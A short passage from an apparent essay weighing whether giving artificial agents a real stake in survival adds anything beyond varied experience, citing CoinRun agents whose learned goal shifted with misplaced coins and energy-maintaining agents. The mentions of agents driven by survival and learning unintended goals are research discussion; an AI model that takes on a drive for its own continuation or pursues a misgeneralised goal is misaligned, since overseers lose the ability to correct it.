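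The functional view is compatible with such a result, because living with damage gives an agent more varied experience. But on that view, the advantage should disappear if the invulnerable agents practised on equally varied problems, much as a few misplaced coins changed what the CoinRun agents learned. If the advantage persisted however much they practised, that would support the idea that a stake in survival contributes something more.

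Yoshida and Man's experiments are the closest to such a test so far. All their agents had to maintain their energy, and whether they helped each other depended on one term in the reward formula. This fits the functional view. A defender of vulnerable machines could object that these agents were never truly mortal, because the program restarted every failed episode.
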